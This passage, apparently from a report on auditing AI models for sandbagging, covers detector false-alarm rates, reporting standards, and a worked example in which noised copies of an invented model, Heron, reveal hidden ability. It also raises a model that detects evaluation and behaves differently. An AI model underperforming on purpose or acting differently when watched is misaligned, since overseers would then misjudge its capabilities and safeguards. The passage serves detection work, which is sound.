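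Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate first and then measured detection. With one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29, so plant operators can judge whether the rate is acceptable. At 0.1%, the best classical statistical detector caught every altered reading in six of the seven attacks on the simulator. On the real facility, its detection rate for one of those six, an artificial oscillation in the flow, fell to 6%. The best neural detector caught all the readings altered by a drifting sensor on the simulator, but 10% on the real facility. The ranking of the detectors was more consistent between the simulator and the facility than their detection rates were, though Blakely calls the association positive without claiming that it is significant.

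The two plants differ in other ways besides one being simulated and the other real, so the study cannot identify what caused the drop. It does suggest that auditors should not assume a detection rate measured on purpose-built sandbaggers will hold for a sandbagger that arose some other way. Noise had a weak effect in the auditing game but a large one on prompted sandbaggers, which also suggests this.

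Blakely's remarks on random seeds apply to noise tests, which often use only five seeds. That is enough to show that a detector's performance varies, but too few to show that it is stable. A detector that fails on 20% of seeds will still succeed on all five 33% of the time. A paired rank test on five seeds also cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if every pair differs in the same direction, so a finding of no significant difference is almost uninformative.

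### What to report

An auditor with one suspect and no baseline cannot give a single trustworthy p-value, but can give readers what they need to apply their own assumptions:

1. The score of every trial, with its noise level and seed, including trials the auditor discarded. Readers can then calculate the mean, the count or any other statistic.
2. The number of trials and the rule for choosing the winner. This includes every benchmark, prompt and scoring rule that could have supplied the headline result. MDRC's *Estimating Statistical Power When Using Multiple Testing Procedures* advises researchers to fix all the tests and the plan for correcting them in advance.
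3. The expected best score as a function of N, next to the same curve under a null model. This shows whether the result grew steadily with the search or came from one unusual copy.
4. Power curves for several effect sizes, under several stated null models.
5. The weakest null model that would overturn the verdict, meaning the smallest departure from the auditor's assumptions that would make the result unremarkable.
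6. A retest of the winning copy on fresh questions, with the threshold set beforehand.

The power curves should use effect sizes chosen before the search. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, power calculated afterwards from the observed result adds little, because it follows mathematically from the p-value, the sample size and the significance level.

Even basic counts are often missing from public reports. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. That result, in Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, was 4 flagged prompts out of 328. But the evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card does not give the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what a user would experience than the share of flagged prompts.

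### The report for an invented model

Suppose a developer is suspicious of a new model, Heron, because it did worse on a chemistry test than its predecessor. An auditor measures Heron again on 100 four-option questions, leaving out the score that caused the suspicion. Heron averages 31% over ten runs. The auditor then scores 500 noised copies of Heron, using a single benchmark, prompt and scoring rule, all fixed in advance. The best copy gets 52 right and the second best gets 44.

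The curve of expected best scores shows where the result came from. The null model is 500 independent copies, each with a true accuracy of 31%.

| Copies searched | Expected best score, Heron | Expected best score, null model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 38 |
| 100 | 43 | 43 |
| 500 | 52 | 45 |

Heron's curve follows the null until the search is so large that it is certain to include one particular copy, and all the evidence against the null comes from that copy.

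The auditor next reports the threshold, the p-value and the power under three null models. The last three columns give the chance that a single exposed copy with the stated true accuracy crosses the threshold.

| Null model | Alarm threshold | Chance that the best of 500 reaches 52 | Exposed copy at 40% | At 50% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% accuracy, independent copies | 50 | 0.5% | 3% | 54% | 98% |
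| 31% accuracy, correlation of 0.8 | 46 | under 0.1% | 13% | 82% | over 99% |
| 34% accuracy, independent copies | 53 | 7.7% | under 1% | 31% | 94% |

The score of 52 raises an alarm under the first two null models but not under the third. The alarm goes away once the copies' true accuracy reaches about 33.5%, only 2.5 points above the measured baseline. Mild noise might lift every copy that much by making the answers easier to grade. The measured baseline could also be that much too low by chance, but this would be unusual because the average of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The search alone therefore leaves the case open. The power columns also show that the search would probably have missed a copy with a true accuracy of 40%, so finding nothing would not have ruled out a modest hidden ability.

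The retest is more decisive. On 200 fresh questions, the winning copy gets 94 right and the original Heron gets 64, a difference of 15 points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. The one-sided p-value is about 0.001 and needs no correction for the 500 copies. The gain is smaller than the 21 points in the search, as expected for a copy chosen for its high score.

Luck is now a poor explanation, and the developer should plan safeguards for a model that can score around 47%. Whether Heron was sandbagging depends on how often benign models show a confirmed gain this large. Suppose the auditor initially put the probability of sandbagging at 10% and thinks the full procedure would produce such a gain in 60% of sandbaggers. The probability of sandbagging is then above 50% only if fewer than one in 15 benign models would show the same gain. To establish that with 95% confidence, the auditor would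 need to test 44 suitable benign models and find the gain in none of them. The auditor should therefore report that noise revealed extra ability and that the cause is unknown, and include the one-in-15 threshold so that anyone who later tests benign models can finish the calculation.

### Is power meaningless without a known null?

A statistician might object to the power columns in Heron's report. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that, in the standard theory of testing, power depends on the test, the sample size, the effect size and the significance level, which is the false-alarm rate the researcher accepts. An auditor without a baseline does not know the false-alarm rate. Any detector can reach 100% power by raising an alarm every time, so a power figure without that rate does not show whether the detector is any good.

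The objection holds for a power figure quoted alone, but once the auditor fixes a threshold, the chance that an exposed copy reaches it does not depend on how benign models behave. For example, a copy with a true accuracy of 50% has a 54% chance of getting at least 50 of 100 questions right, whatever the null model is. The null model determines which threshold is acceptable, so the report gives several thresholds, each with its own power.

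The auditor may also be able to put an upper bound on the false-alarm rate without knowing its exact value. Kaur notes that such a bound gives a lower bound on how informative a clean result is, and the same reasoning applies to alarms. If the power is 60% and six clean models raise no alarm, the false-alarm rate is at most 39% with 95% confidence, so an alarm multiplies the odds of sandbagging by at least 1.5. If 59 clean models raise no alarm, the factor is at least 12. Without suitable clean models, the auditor has no such bound, and an alarm may be no evidence of sandbagging, however high the power.

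The effect size is also an assumption, and the auditor can defend it only with positive controls that resemble the suspect model. Kaur raises the hardest case, a model that detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently. Its response to the test could be weaker than any control's, and the true power would then be lower than every curve in the report.
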